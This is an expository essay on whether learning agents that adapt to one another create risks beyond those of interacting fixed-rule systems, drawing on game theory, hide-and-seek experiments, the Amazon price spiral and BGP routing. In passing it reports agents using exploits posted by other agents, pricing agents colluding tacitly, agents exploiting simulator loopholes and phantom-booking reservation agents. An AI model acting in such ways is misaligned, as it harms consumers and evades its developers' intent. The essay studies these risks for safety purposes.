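# Co-adapting learning agents and fixed-rule automation: which is the source of new risk?

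## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Co-adaptation happens when two or more agents change how they act in response to one another. An agent here is any system that observes part of its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, a bidding program in an online auction, or a language model with access to a browser. Fixed-rule automation, such as a thermostat, also observes and acts, but a designer set the rule that links its observations to its actions, and that rule does not change in use. A learning agent changes its own rule in response to the results it gets.

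Some researchers hold that a group of learning agents is dangerous in a way that a group of machines that follow fixed rules is not. The fullest case for this view is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. The foundation's February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, contrasts agents that adapt to events with the "more passive, static AI services" most people know, such as chatbots and image generators. If this contrast holds, much current safety testing is misdirected, because developers mostly test their systems one at a time. Otherwise, engineers have dealt with the problem before and already have many of the tools for it.

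### Four premises

The argument runs in four steps. Hammond and colleagues supply material for each of them, though they do not arrange it as a proof.

1. Deployed agents keep learning.
2. Each agent's learning alters the environment in which the others learn.
3. The joint result differs in kind from anything that fixed components produce.
4. Tests of fixed components therefore cannot anticipate it.

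Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, which follows almost directly from the definitions below. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the change each agent faces comes from the structured learning of the others, so the agent cannot average it away as noise.

Premise 1 is a forecast. Hammond and colleagues expect that agents that adapt while deployed will have an advantage over those that do not, and that competition will make them more common. They also observe that model cards, the standard documents describing how a developer built and tested a model, apply to single systems "frozen before deployment". In early 2025, the foundation conceded in its notice that most of the dynamics in the report had not yet emerged. Serious incidents among interacting agents have happened since, but such incidents are not in themselves evidence that the agents were learning.

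Most of the disagreement is over premise 3, and it carries over to premise 4. On the co-adaptation view, mutual learning is a new source of risk, and all four premises hold or soon will. On the fixed-rule view, interaction among unchanging rules already produces loops, jams and cascades, so learning adds few new kinds of problem. On the frozen-agent view, the more immediate danger comes from capable agents that read and act on one another's messages, even though their weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) never change.

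The frozen-agent view has gained support this year. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic says an increase in real-world interactions between agents is imminent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that became more capable by using exploits other agents had posted on a shared message board, and reading a post requires no change to an agent's weights. In experiments reported in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seller agents drifted into keeping prices high together without any explicit channel for agreeing to do so.

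### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for only one. Both follow the same rule: if something blocks the way, stop, wait two seconds, then go. When they arrive together, both stop, wait two seconds, go, and stop again. They repeat this until a battery runs out or somebody moves one of them.

Testing either robot alone would miss the problem, since a lone robot rolls straight through. But a single test with both robots at the same door finds the deadlock in a few seconds, and that result will still hold next year. An engineer can then give one robot a longer wait, run the test again and sign off the repair, which will also last.

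Now suppose each robot adjusts its wait from experience, shortening it a little whenever it loses time at the door and lengthening it after a near-collision. On the first day, someone walks past and briefly delays one robot, which breaks the tie, and the two waits drift apart. By week ten, one robot may wait half a second and the other four seconds. That works fairly well, though the slower robot's parcels arrive later. With a different first day, both robots might shorten their waits until they nearly collide, lengthen them together, and start again. Either way, the engineers' report accurately described the pair they tested, which waited two seconds each, but the robots no longer behave that way in week ten.

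Learning may have removed the deadlock in this story. It has also removed the engineers' grounds for saying what the robots will do.

### Policies, environments and games

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. For the first pair of robots, the policy includes "wait two seconds". A policy may involve chance. For example, a robot could toss a coin at every blocked door and go if it lands heads.

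The standard model of one agent learning by trial and error is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent's task is to find a policy that earns the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

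All of this assumes that $P$ does not change. An environment is stationary when the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a stationary environment "contains no other adaptive agents", so the theory can include a second agent only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He called this view solipsistic.

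An environment can be stationary and still be unpredictable. The coin-tossing robot is impossible to predict on any one occasion, but it gives its partner a stationary environment because the odds never change. Discussions of AI agents often blur this distinction. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva contrast older autonomous systems, which followed a known set of rules, with agents built on language models, whose workings are hard to inspect and which may respond differently to the same input. These differences make an agent harder to predict, but they don't support premise 1 or premise 2, because an opaque, random agent can still have a completely fixed policy.

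Theorists model several agents with a Markov game, in which the next state depends on every agent's action, $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$, and each agent has its own reward. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a post by the University of Edinburgh research group UoE Agents, notes that game theorists call this a stochastic game, the name Shapley gave it in 1953. The post also points out that papers often state the problem as each agent maximising its own reward, which is incomplete because the reward a policy gets depends on the other agents' policies. Nobody can judge one agent's policy without knowing the others'. For example, a two-second wait works very well if the other robot waits four seconds, but fails if the other robot also waits two.

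The usual fix is to judge all the agents' policies together. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. In the doorway example, two obvious equilibria are that the first robot always yields or that the second does. Two robots that both wait two seconds are not in equilibrium, since either would do better with a different wait. Robots with fixed rules can still keep those waits forever, whereas learning robots would change them. With finitely many agents, states and actions, and with later rewards discounted, there is always at least one equilibrium in which each agent's policy stays the same over time. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) traces the general proof to Fink and Takahashi, working separately in 1964. The theorem does not show that agents learning side by side will reach such an equilibrium.

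### What changes when agents adapt

Equilibrium is a static idea, and Hammond and colleagues find it too limited for risks that develop over time. They instead describe a group of agents as a dynamical system, which is a set of variables that change according to equations with certain parameters. This lets them clearly distinguish two kinds of agent.

With non-adaptive agents, the variables are the agents' actions and the state of their environment. How these change depends on the agents' strategies (also called policies), the dynamics of the environment, and fixed parameters such as the weights of a neural network. With adaptive agents, the strategies are also variables. Learning algorithms govern how they change, and the parameters are the settings of those algorithms, such as the learning rate, which determines how much a strategy changes at each update.

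In symbols, let $x$ stand for the actions and the state of the environment, and $\theta$ for the agents' policies. Leaving chance aside, the two cases are

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t;\, \theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) = G(x_t, \theta_t;\, \eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At the doorway, $x$ covers where the robots are and whether they are moving, and $\theta$ is the pair of waiting times. In the first equation the waits are constants that an engineer can look up. In the second they have a history.

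The definition gives the co-adaptation view only limited support, because both equations describe dynamical systems, and either kind can loop. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a single non-adaptive agent can get stuck in a loop, and write that several adaptive ones provide "greater opportunity for instabilities to arise". Their claim is about how much instability arises and how often, so it doesn't establish the difference in kind that premise 3 requires.

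A defender of premise 3 can reply that a test of fixed agents covers the system at only one value of $\theta$. If $\theta$ changes, the system passes through untested values, and its behaviour along the way depends on the order of earlier events. Each stretch of that behaviour may look familiar to anyone who has watched fixed machines jam, but fixed machines don't move through a series of $\theta$ values. This seems to be the best version of the premise. It makes the difference one of coverage, meaning how much anyone can learn about next month's behaviour from an observation made today. It also relies on a clear distinction between a policy and a mere internal counter or memory, which is harder to draw than the two equations make it look.

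### New, harmful, untestable

Much of the argument over co-adaptation runs three questions together. Is the behaviour new? Is it harmful? Is it impossible to test for?

Whether a risk is new depends on what it is compared with. Hammond and colleagues cite Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of how good each action is in each state. Under modest conditions, a single agent using this method is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, but several agents with partly conflicting interests can cycle without ever reaching one. This result compares many learners with one learner, whereas premise 3 requires a comparison between many learners and many fixed machines. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) has the same gap. It argues that agents who would never spread misinformation on their own may still produce a cascade of false belief as a population. That may be true,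 but such a cascade requires many agents that pass information on, and fixed programs can do this too.

Whether a behaviour is harmful is separate from whether it is new. The two-second deadlock is harmful even though it is old, and a new behaviour, such as two robots learning to take turns, could be welcome. Hammond and colleagues grant that cycles "need not carry any risk" and that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems when they wrote. They worry because instability can undo a property people rely on. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so it makes sense for everyone to bid what the item is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and colleagues in which automated bidders failed to settle on those true values, so the auction no longer produced the honest bidding it was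 designed to secure.

Several recent works on testing reach a conclusion that sounds like premise 4. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which each pass their own evaluations can still fail together. It recommends assembling all of them in a sandbox, configured as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds, since such failures often take time to appear. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) sees somewhat more value in component tests, holding that their results stay informative after integration, so testers of the whole system can concentrate on the interactions. But where agents share a memory, a synchronised shift can affect all of them at once, and observing any single component would not reveal it. The number of tests needed for the whole system also grows exponentially with the number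 of agents.

Most of this is also true of the two-second robots. They don't learn, but it still takes a joint test to catch their deadlock, because a component test misses it. Learning adds the problem that the joint test goes out of date.

Littman's 1994 experiment shows how far a test result can depend on the partner. He built a toy two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. One player trained by Q-learning for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random, and he then froze its policy. The frozen player won 99.4% of its games against the random opponent, 26.1% against a simple hand-programmed opponent, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. It always made the same move in the same situation, and in this game a learner can find a perfect defence against any attack that predictable.

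The second half of the experiment fits premise 4 less well. Littman also trained players to do as well as possible against the worst opponent they could meet. One of these, which had practised against another learner of the same design, won 37.5% of its games against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. A perfect player of this type would have broken even, however much its opponent learned. So some guarantees about a single component still hold when its partner learns. Littman's guarantee applies to two players whose interests are exactly opposed, which is not the case for two robots trying to get through the same door.

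## The case that learning agents destabilise one another

Q-learning is one of many methods with a guarantee for a single agent. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) write in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that most of these guarantees "break apart" once two or more agents learn at the same time. Researchers call this the moving target problem. The co-adaptation view is based on this problem, which takes only a little algebra to derive.

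### What one agent sees of the others

In a Markov game, write $a_i$ for the action of agent $i$ and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others, and let $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ be the probability that the others' policies pick that combination in state $s$. Agent $i$ controls only $a_i$. The transition probabilities and rewards that it faces are therefore averages over what the others might do:

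$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$$r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

If the others never change their policies, both averages stay constant and agent $i$ has an ordinary single-agent problem. If they update their policies, the weights in the sums change, and so do $P_i$ and $r_i$. (The exception is an update that makes no difference to agent $i$, such as a robot finding a better route through a corridor that agent $i$ never enters.)

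Suppose a robot at the doorway gets through if it goes while the other waits, and fails if both go. While the other robot goes 20% of the time, going works 80% of the time. Once the other has learned to go 70% of the time, going works only 30% of the time. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the underlying environment stay the same.

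Some training methods take advantage of the fact that the underlying probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ never change. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes the centralised critic, a component that evaluates each agent's actions during training and has access to the other agents' observations and actions. With that information, the environment looks stationary again. This helps a developer who trains all the agents in one laboratory, but not two rival firms whose bidding programs learn from each other's bids in a live auction.

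### Where the convergence proof fails

Q-learning's estimate for each state and action, $Q(s,a)$, stands for the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards a new sample:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha_t \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards.

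The proof that this works for one agent uses an operator $T$, which takes a whole table of estimates and replaces each entry with the exact average of the sample, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Applying $T$ to any two tables shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. It follows that there is exactly one table, $Q^*$, that $T$ leaves unchanged, and that applying $T$ repeatedly leads to $Q^*$ from any starting point. The agent sees only noisy samples, but the noise averages to zero. It washes out if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rates meet two standard conditions, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, trace to Robbins and Monro's work of 1951:

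$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition ensures that the steps add up to enough to overcome a bad start, and the second ensures that they shrink fast enough for the estimates to settle.

But $T$ depends on the transition probabilities and rewards. When the other agents learn, $P_i$ and $r_i$ change, so the single operator $T$ becomes a sequence of operators $T_t$. Each of these still shrinks gaps, and each has its own table that it leaves unchanged. We can no longer infer that the estimates reach $Q^*$ from the fact that every update pulls towards it, because there is no longer a single $Q^*$. Relative to any fixed target, the error in each sample is now biased in whichever direction the other agents have moved, and averaging doesn't remove bias. The shrinking learning rate makes this worse, since the agent gives less and less weight to new evidence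 while its old evidence goes out of date. A constant rate would let the agent keep following the target, but its estimates would never settle.

Many deep learning agents save past interactions and train on them repeatedly. Papoudakis and colleagues warn that interactions recorded against a partner's old policy may no longer be relevant.

Learning can still succeed when the proof fails. If the other agents' behaviour settles, $T_t$ settles too, and Maisonhaute and colleagues note that agents can learn successfully in some non-stationary environments. The derivation shows only that the usual guarantee no longer holds. We need an example to show that learners can drive one another away from equilibrium.

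### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ, and the mismatcher's score is the reverse. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time.

Let $x$ be the matcher's bias and $y$ the mismatcher's, on a scale where $-1$ means always tails, 0 means 50/50 and 1 means always heads. The matcher's expected score per round is $xy$, and the mismatcher's is $-xy$.

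Suppose both are gradient learners, which means that each shifts its probability of heads in whichever direction raises its score, by an amount equal to the learning rate times the slope. For the matcher, the slope is $2y$. With a learning rate of 0.05, its probability of heads moves by $0.1y$ and its bias, which runs over a scale twice as long, moves by $0.2y$. The mismatcher's update has the opposite sign:

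$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.2\,x_t$$

In the first test, only the matcher learns. Its partner is fixed at $y = 0.1$ and shows heads 55% of the time. The matcher starts at 50/50, and its bias towards heads rises by 0.02 at every step. After 50 steps it always shows heads, which is the best reply to that partner. The mismatcher does equally well in the corresponding test, so on this evidence both learners work.

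When the two agents play each other, starting from $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0$, the mismatcher begins to favour tails. After eight steps the matcher's bias has almost vanished, but the mismatcher's has reached about $-0.12$, so the matcher follows it towards tails, and the mismatcher then moves back towards heads. After 32 steps they have completed a full cycle, and the matcher favours heads again, with a bias of 0.19 instead of 0.1.

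Adding the squares of the two updates shows that this always happens:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.04\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by about 2% at each step, and tenfold in about 117 steps. Soon after that, the biases hit their limits, and the pair keeps circling near the edge of the possible range. Two players who tossed fair coins without learning would have stayed in equilibrium.

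The instability here depends on the learning rule. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the outward drift about a hundred times slower but doesn't stop it, while some other rules do settle in this game. Testing a learner against a frozen partner is misleading, but a joint test would expose the problem, because the two learners would visibly circle if they played each other for 32 steps.

### An environment that responds

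*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI development as a whole. Like Littman, it uses the word "solipsistic", but to describe developers who train a system on fixed data, tune it against a fixed reward model and score it on fixed benchmarks. Once deployed, the system operates among people, institutions and other programs that react to it.

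They call the result endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that deploying a policy $\pi$ itself changes the transition probabilities or rewards, because others adapt to $\pi$. (A related idea, performative prediction, covers forecasts that alter what they forecast.) The train-test-deploy gap is the difference between how well a policy does on historical data and how well it does after others have responded:

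$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

They illustrate this with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings so that their own users always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices in response to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done what its developer asked.

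They also argue that exploiting a pattern tends to destroy it, which they call the self-undermining property. Matching pennies can show how this works. Suppose that in the historical data the mismatcher had a steady bias of 0.1 towards heads. On that data, a matcher with bias $x$ would score $0.1x$, so a developer would push $x$ all the way to 1. But suppose the live mismatcher notices the matcher's bias and adjusts its own to $0.1 - 0.2x$. The real score is then

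$$x(0.1 - 0.2x) = 0.1x - 0.2x^2,$$

which peaks at $x = 0.25$. Beyond that point, every improvement on the historical data makes the deployed policy worse. At $x = 1$ the data predict a gain of 0.1 per round, and the matcher actually loses 0.1.

Trivedi and colleagues sketch a proof that this happens under certain conditions. The other agents must respond optimally and adjust smoothly, the pattern must depend on the others staying as they were, their adaptation must hurt the deployed agent, and that harm must outweigh the direct gain. The result depends mostly on the last two conditions, which hold in matching pennies but not at the doorway, where a robot that learns to yield helps its partner. The proof therefore describes a mechanism but doesn't establish how common it is. The further claim that more capable systems provoke sharper reactions is plausible, but Trivedi and colleagues don't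 measure it.

Their position paper takes its evidence from other people's studies. Some of the examples fit the argument well, such as the decades-long contest between search engines and the tools people use to game their rankings, or pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. Others fit less well. In one, devices on an electricity grid all respond to the same price signal and then all withdraw when the price spikes, which devices with fixed rules could also do.

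Endogenous non-stationarity, by definition, also requires only that the others adapt. A deployed agent with a frozen policy could still suffer from it if customers or competitors learned to exploit that policy. This extends the argument to many more systems, but it means the AI agent's own learning isn't always the source of the trouble.

### Why weather is different

Snow closes roads and demand jumps before Christmas, so any delivery robot's environment changes whether or not other robots are learning. Trivedi and colleagues classify such changes as exogenous because they would have happened whatever the agent did.

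This greatly affects what anyone can learn from past data. An engineer can test ten candidate policies against last winter's weather records, because the snow would have fallen on the same days under all ten. The engineer can't reuse records of a rival's behaviour this way, because the rival was responding to the policy running at the time and would have behaved differently towards another.

The same problem affects regret, a standard measure of a learner's performance. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. Suppose a matcher played 100 rounds and its opponent showed heads in 60 of them. Always showing heads would have won 60 rounds and lost 40, for a score of 20. That figure would be correct if the opponent's choices came from a source that doesn't react to the matcher, such as a weather station. But an attentive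 opponent would have noticed the run of heads and switched to tails, so the 20 points were never available. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues therefore call the standard definition of regret inadequate against an adversary that adapts during play.

Responsive change can also target what an agent has learned. A competitor has a reason to remove the pattern that the agent is profiting from, whereas snow falls on good and bad routes alike. Targeted change isn't always more harmful, since a bad storm can cost a delivery company more than any rival. The distinction between responsive and exogenous change isn't always clear either. Christmas demand is exogenous, but customers who delay buying because they have learned that a shop cuts its prices every January are responding to the shop's policy.

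Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system could struggle to predict how others will respond, because a large deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data and others may adapt to the prediction itself. A model of an opponent also has to include the opponent's model of the agent, and so on, so the modeller has to stop somewhere. These are good reasons to expect prediction errors, but they don't show that prediction is useless, and it would work well in a game as small as matching pennies.

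### Autocurricula

Some researchers have welcomed the same mechanism as a source of progress. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to keep AI agents learning without people having to design new tasks for them. They ask the reader to imagine someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player learns to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. But when a second player places white stones, it becomes a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

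An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that a group of adapting agents generates for itself. When one agent finds a good strategy, the others face a new problem, and their solutions create a new problem for the first. Agents normally have to choose between exploiting what they know and exploring to find something better. In an autocurriculum, an agent that only exploits still reaches new strategies, because the value of its current policy keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

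(The vocabulary can confuse. Leibo and colleagues call a challenge from another agent "exogenous" because it comes from outside the agent. Trivedi and colleagues, with Leibo among them, call such changes "endogenous" because the agent's own policy provokes them.)

Autocurricula don't always produce progress. In rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same three strategies forever. The same can happen in more complex games if agents forget how to beat old strategies, which then become useful again. Developers who train a system against copies of itself therefore usually include many of its older versions among the opponents.

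### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from an OpenAI experiment in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and $-1$ when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. The agents got no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

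| New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
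| Hiders lock every box before building | After box riding |

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps, and box riding surprised them. It worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could carry the box with it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective, describes an earlier surprise in the first builds, where the playing area had no boundary and agents could escape by running away forever until the researchers closed that loophole.

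This strongly supports one part of the co-adaptation view. An inspector who froze both teams at 110 million games and tested them together would have found the ramps locked and the hiders safe. That finding would have held for a long time, until seekers came over the wall on a box. To foresee this, the inspector would have needed to test the learning process, because the frozen policies showed no sign of the change.

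The hide-and-seek experiment is weaker support for the claim that such behaviour is impossible to anticipate. Baker and colleagues plotted the average of three independent training runs and describe the sequence as fairly robust, provided they randomised the environment enough. Anyone who had watched one run would have had a good idea what to expect from the next. They also acknowledge that the environment limits the possible strategies and probably wouldn't yield more than the six stages. Box riding relied on a flaw in the simulator, which the seekers exploited because the hiders had closed off the easier route.

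The experiment compared the competing agents with agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, not with fixed-rule machines. The curiosity-driven agents moved the boxes far less when they had the full set of observations. Competition produced tool use that this kind of curiosity mostly didn't. The experiment did not test how much trouble a large collection of fixed-rule hiders and seekers might have caused.

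### Faster successors

In 2019 each new strategy took millions of games to appear, which would have given an observer plenty of warning. Newer agents may not give as much. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeats the game with agents that use "reflective playbooks" and are based on foundation models, large networks that have already learned about objects and tools from the web. These agents reached similar tool-use strategies rapidly, without the long period of blind trial and error. If that result carries over to other settings, the time between a strategy and its counter-strategy could become much shorter than the time between safety tests.

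Other recent experiments show arms races with fairly orderly results. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), an attacker and a team of defenders trained against each other, and their performance rose overall, with oscillations. The trained agents were still easy to describe, because the attacker used the same tactic in 98.2% of episodes and the defenders spread out cooperatively in 92.6%.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to compete against all the earlier ones. Separate runs converged on similar behaviour, and the programs became more robust against opponents in general. This is some evidence against the idea that continued adaptation must make behaviour less predictable. But the setup favoured stability, because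 a program couldn't succeed by beating only its latest rival.

An arms race can also make the attacker less effective. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, market manipulation in which a trader places orders to mislead others about supply or demand. As the researchers refined their detectors, the spoofing strategy adapted and kept evading them, but it had to look more and more like honest trading and became less effective at moving the price. Hammond and colleagues caution that more sophisticated spoofing might escape this trade-off.

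## The case that fixed rules interacting are risky enough

A sceptic could accept the whole case for co-adaptation and still question how much risk learning adds. Long before anyone deployed learning agents, people studied systems whose parts each worked as intended but failed together. On the fixed-rule view, such failures come from the connections between the parts, especially where one part's output feeds back to it through the others and nothing along the way dampens a change.

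### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known version of this argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents*, he compares technologies by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a simple ("linear") system, each part mostly affects the next one in a planned sequence, as on an assembly line. In a complex system, parts also affect each other outside that sequence. For example, a leaking pipe might drip onto unrelated electronics. Tight coupling means the parts have no slack between them, so a change in one passes straight to the next.

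Complexity makes designers likely to miss some interactions, and tight coupling leaves operators too little time to step in. Perrow concluded that a technology with both properties will eventually have accidents, however well people build and run it. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book, explains that he distinguished them from ordinary component failures by whether the designers had anticipated how the failures interacted. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

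Critics consider Perrow too pessimistic about what engineers can do. His theory is also hard to refute, since it predicts that an accident will happen but not when. It only partly supports the fixed-rule view, because the accidents he describes typically begin with small failures that spread, and his systems include human operators, who learn and make mistakes. A clearer example would involve no failed parts and no human operators.

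### Misbehaviour in computer systems

Computing supplies many such cases. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, proposed in 2006 that researchers classify them. By emergent misbehaviour he meant unwanted behaviour that nobody can predict by analysing anything simpler than the whole system. His categories include:

- **Thrashing:** components spend more effort switching between tasks than doing them.
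- **Livelock:** components keep acting but make no progress. Strictly speaking, this is what happens to the two-second robots at the doorway.
- **Unwanted synchronisation:** components that should act independently, such as routers sending out updates, fall into step.

His separate classification of causes includes massive scale, decentralised control, misconfiguration, unexpected loads and a lack of composability, which means that combining sound components doesn't guarantee a sound system. None of these causes requires a component to learn.

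One of Mogul's examples is the Ethernet capture effect. Computers on early Ethernet networks shared a cable, and when two transmitted at once, the collision corrupted both messages. Each computer then waited a random number of time slots before trying again. After the first collision, it waited either 0 or 1 slots, and the number of choices doubled with each further collision over the same message. Once the message got through, the computer went back to the original two choices for its next message.

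Suppose messages from computers A and B collide on a shared cable, and A wins the retry. If A has another message ready, the two collide again, but now A chooses from two waiting times and B from four. A goes first with probability 5/8 and B with probability 1/8; otherwise they collide again. If A wins again, B chooses from eight waiting times after the next collision, and A's chance of going first rises to 13/16. The rule is meant to share the cable, but it lets one computer monopolise it for a while. This happens without any change to the rule, because the choice of waiting times depends on each computer's count of collisions.

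Another of his examples, London's Millennium Footbridge, fits the fixed-rule view less well because the pedestrians who made it sway also adapted their steps to the swaying.

It's also debatable whether "emergent" describes the system or just the engineers' ignorance. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a discussion among students on a Brown University course, could not see how emergent misbehaviour differed from an ordinary design flaw. His classmate James Tavares expected the category to shrink as programmers learned to avoid old mistakes. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, similarly thought such failures were probably just unexpected, although he allowed that treating them as a different kind of failure could be useful in sufficiently complicated systems. This objection applies equally to the co-adaptation view, since designers surprised by a failure might have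 foreseen it with more effort.

### Loops and delays

Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, describe a mechanism behind many of these cases. The parts together produce the behaviour of the whole, which in turn constrains the parts. In a traffic jam, for instance, the cars make up the jam, and the jam limits how fast each car can go. Such loops can run through channels missing from the designers' diagrams. One machine may change something in the physical environment that another machine's sensor picks up, without either sending a message.

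They also cite earlier researchers who found that varying time delays play a key role. Even a constant delay can cause trouble. Suppose ten programs each send one job a second to whichever of two servers had the shorter queue in the latest report, and the reports come out every ten seconds. All ten programs choose the same server, which receives 100 jobs before the next report while the other receives none. If the servers can clear their queues quickly enough, all ten programs switch to the other server after the next report. The load stays unbalanced even though each program follows a reasonable rule for balancing it.

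### The $23.7 million textbook

A small incident on Amazon in 2011 shows how two fixed rules can get out of control when they interact. The biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence. *The $23 Million Book* (2011) quotes Eisen's account that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

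In Eisen's reconstruction, two sellers set their prices automatically, one at 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other at 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each rule makes sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. The second may have relied on a better reputation to justify a higher price, or it may have had no copy of the book and planned to buy the rival's if an order came in.

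Let $p_t$ be the second seller's price after round $t$. In the next round the first seller charges $0.9983\,p_t$, and the second responds with

$$p_{t+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983\,p_t \approx 1.2684\,p_t.$$

The price therefore rises by about 26.8% a round and doubles roughly every three rounds. When the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91, the rule set the other's price at about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds bring it to about $23.7 million. *How a book about flies cost $23.7 million on Amazon* (Baker, 2011) gives the actual price as $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The calculated price is within $50 of that figure, which is good evidence that the two ratios are right.

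Testing each program alone would have found nothing wrong. Against a rival fixed at $40, the first program charges $39.93 and the second charges $50.82, and neither price changes after that. Whether the two programs are stable together depends on the product of their ratios. If the product is above 1, the price climbs without limit. If it is below 1, the price falls towards zero, as it would if both sellers undercut each other.

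The price grows by a constant factor each round, as the distance from equilibrium did for the two learners in matching pennies. But here the rules for setting prices stay the same.

The incident did little harm, and the sellers could have prevented it easily. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb.

### Three networks that never settle

The sellers' rules had a point of balance at a price of zero, but other sets of fixed rules have no stable outcome. The clearest proof comes from internet routing.

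The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find paths to one another. Each network announces to its neighbours the path it currently uses to reach a destination. It chooses that path from the ones its neighbours have announced, using a ranking that its operators set. The operators may rank a longer path above a shorter one, perhaps because it's cheaper.

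Varadhan and colleagues had shown that such rankings can conflict so badly that the networks never settle on a set of paths. Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, gave a simple example in 1999. Networks 1, 2 and 3 all have a direct link to network 0, where the destination is. They are also linked to each other in a ring. Each ranks one two-step path above its direct one:

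- Network 1 prefers to go through 3.
- Network 2 prefers to go through 1.
- Network 3 prefers to go through 2.

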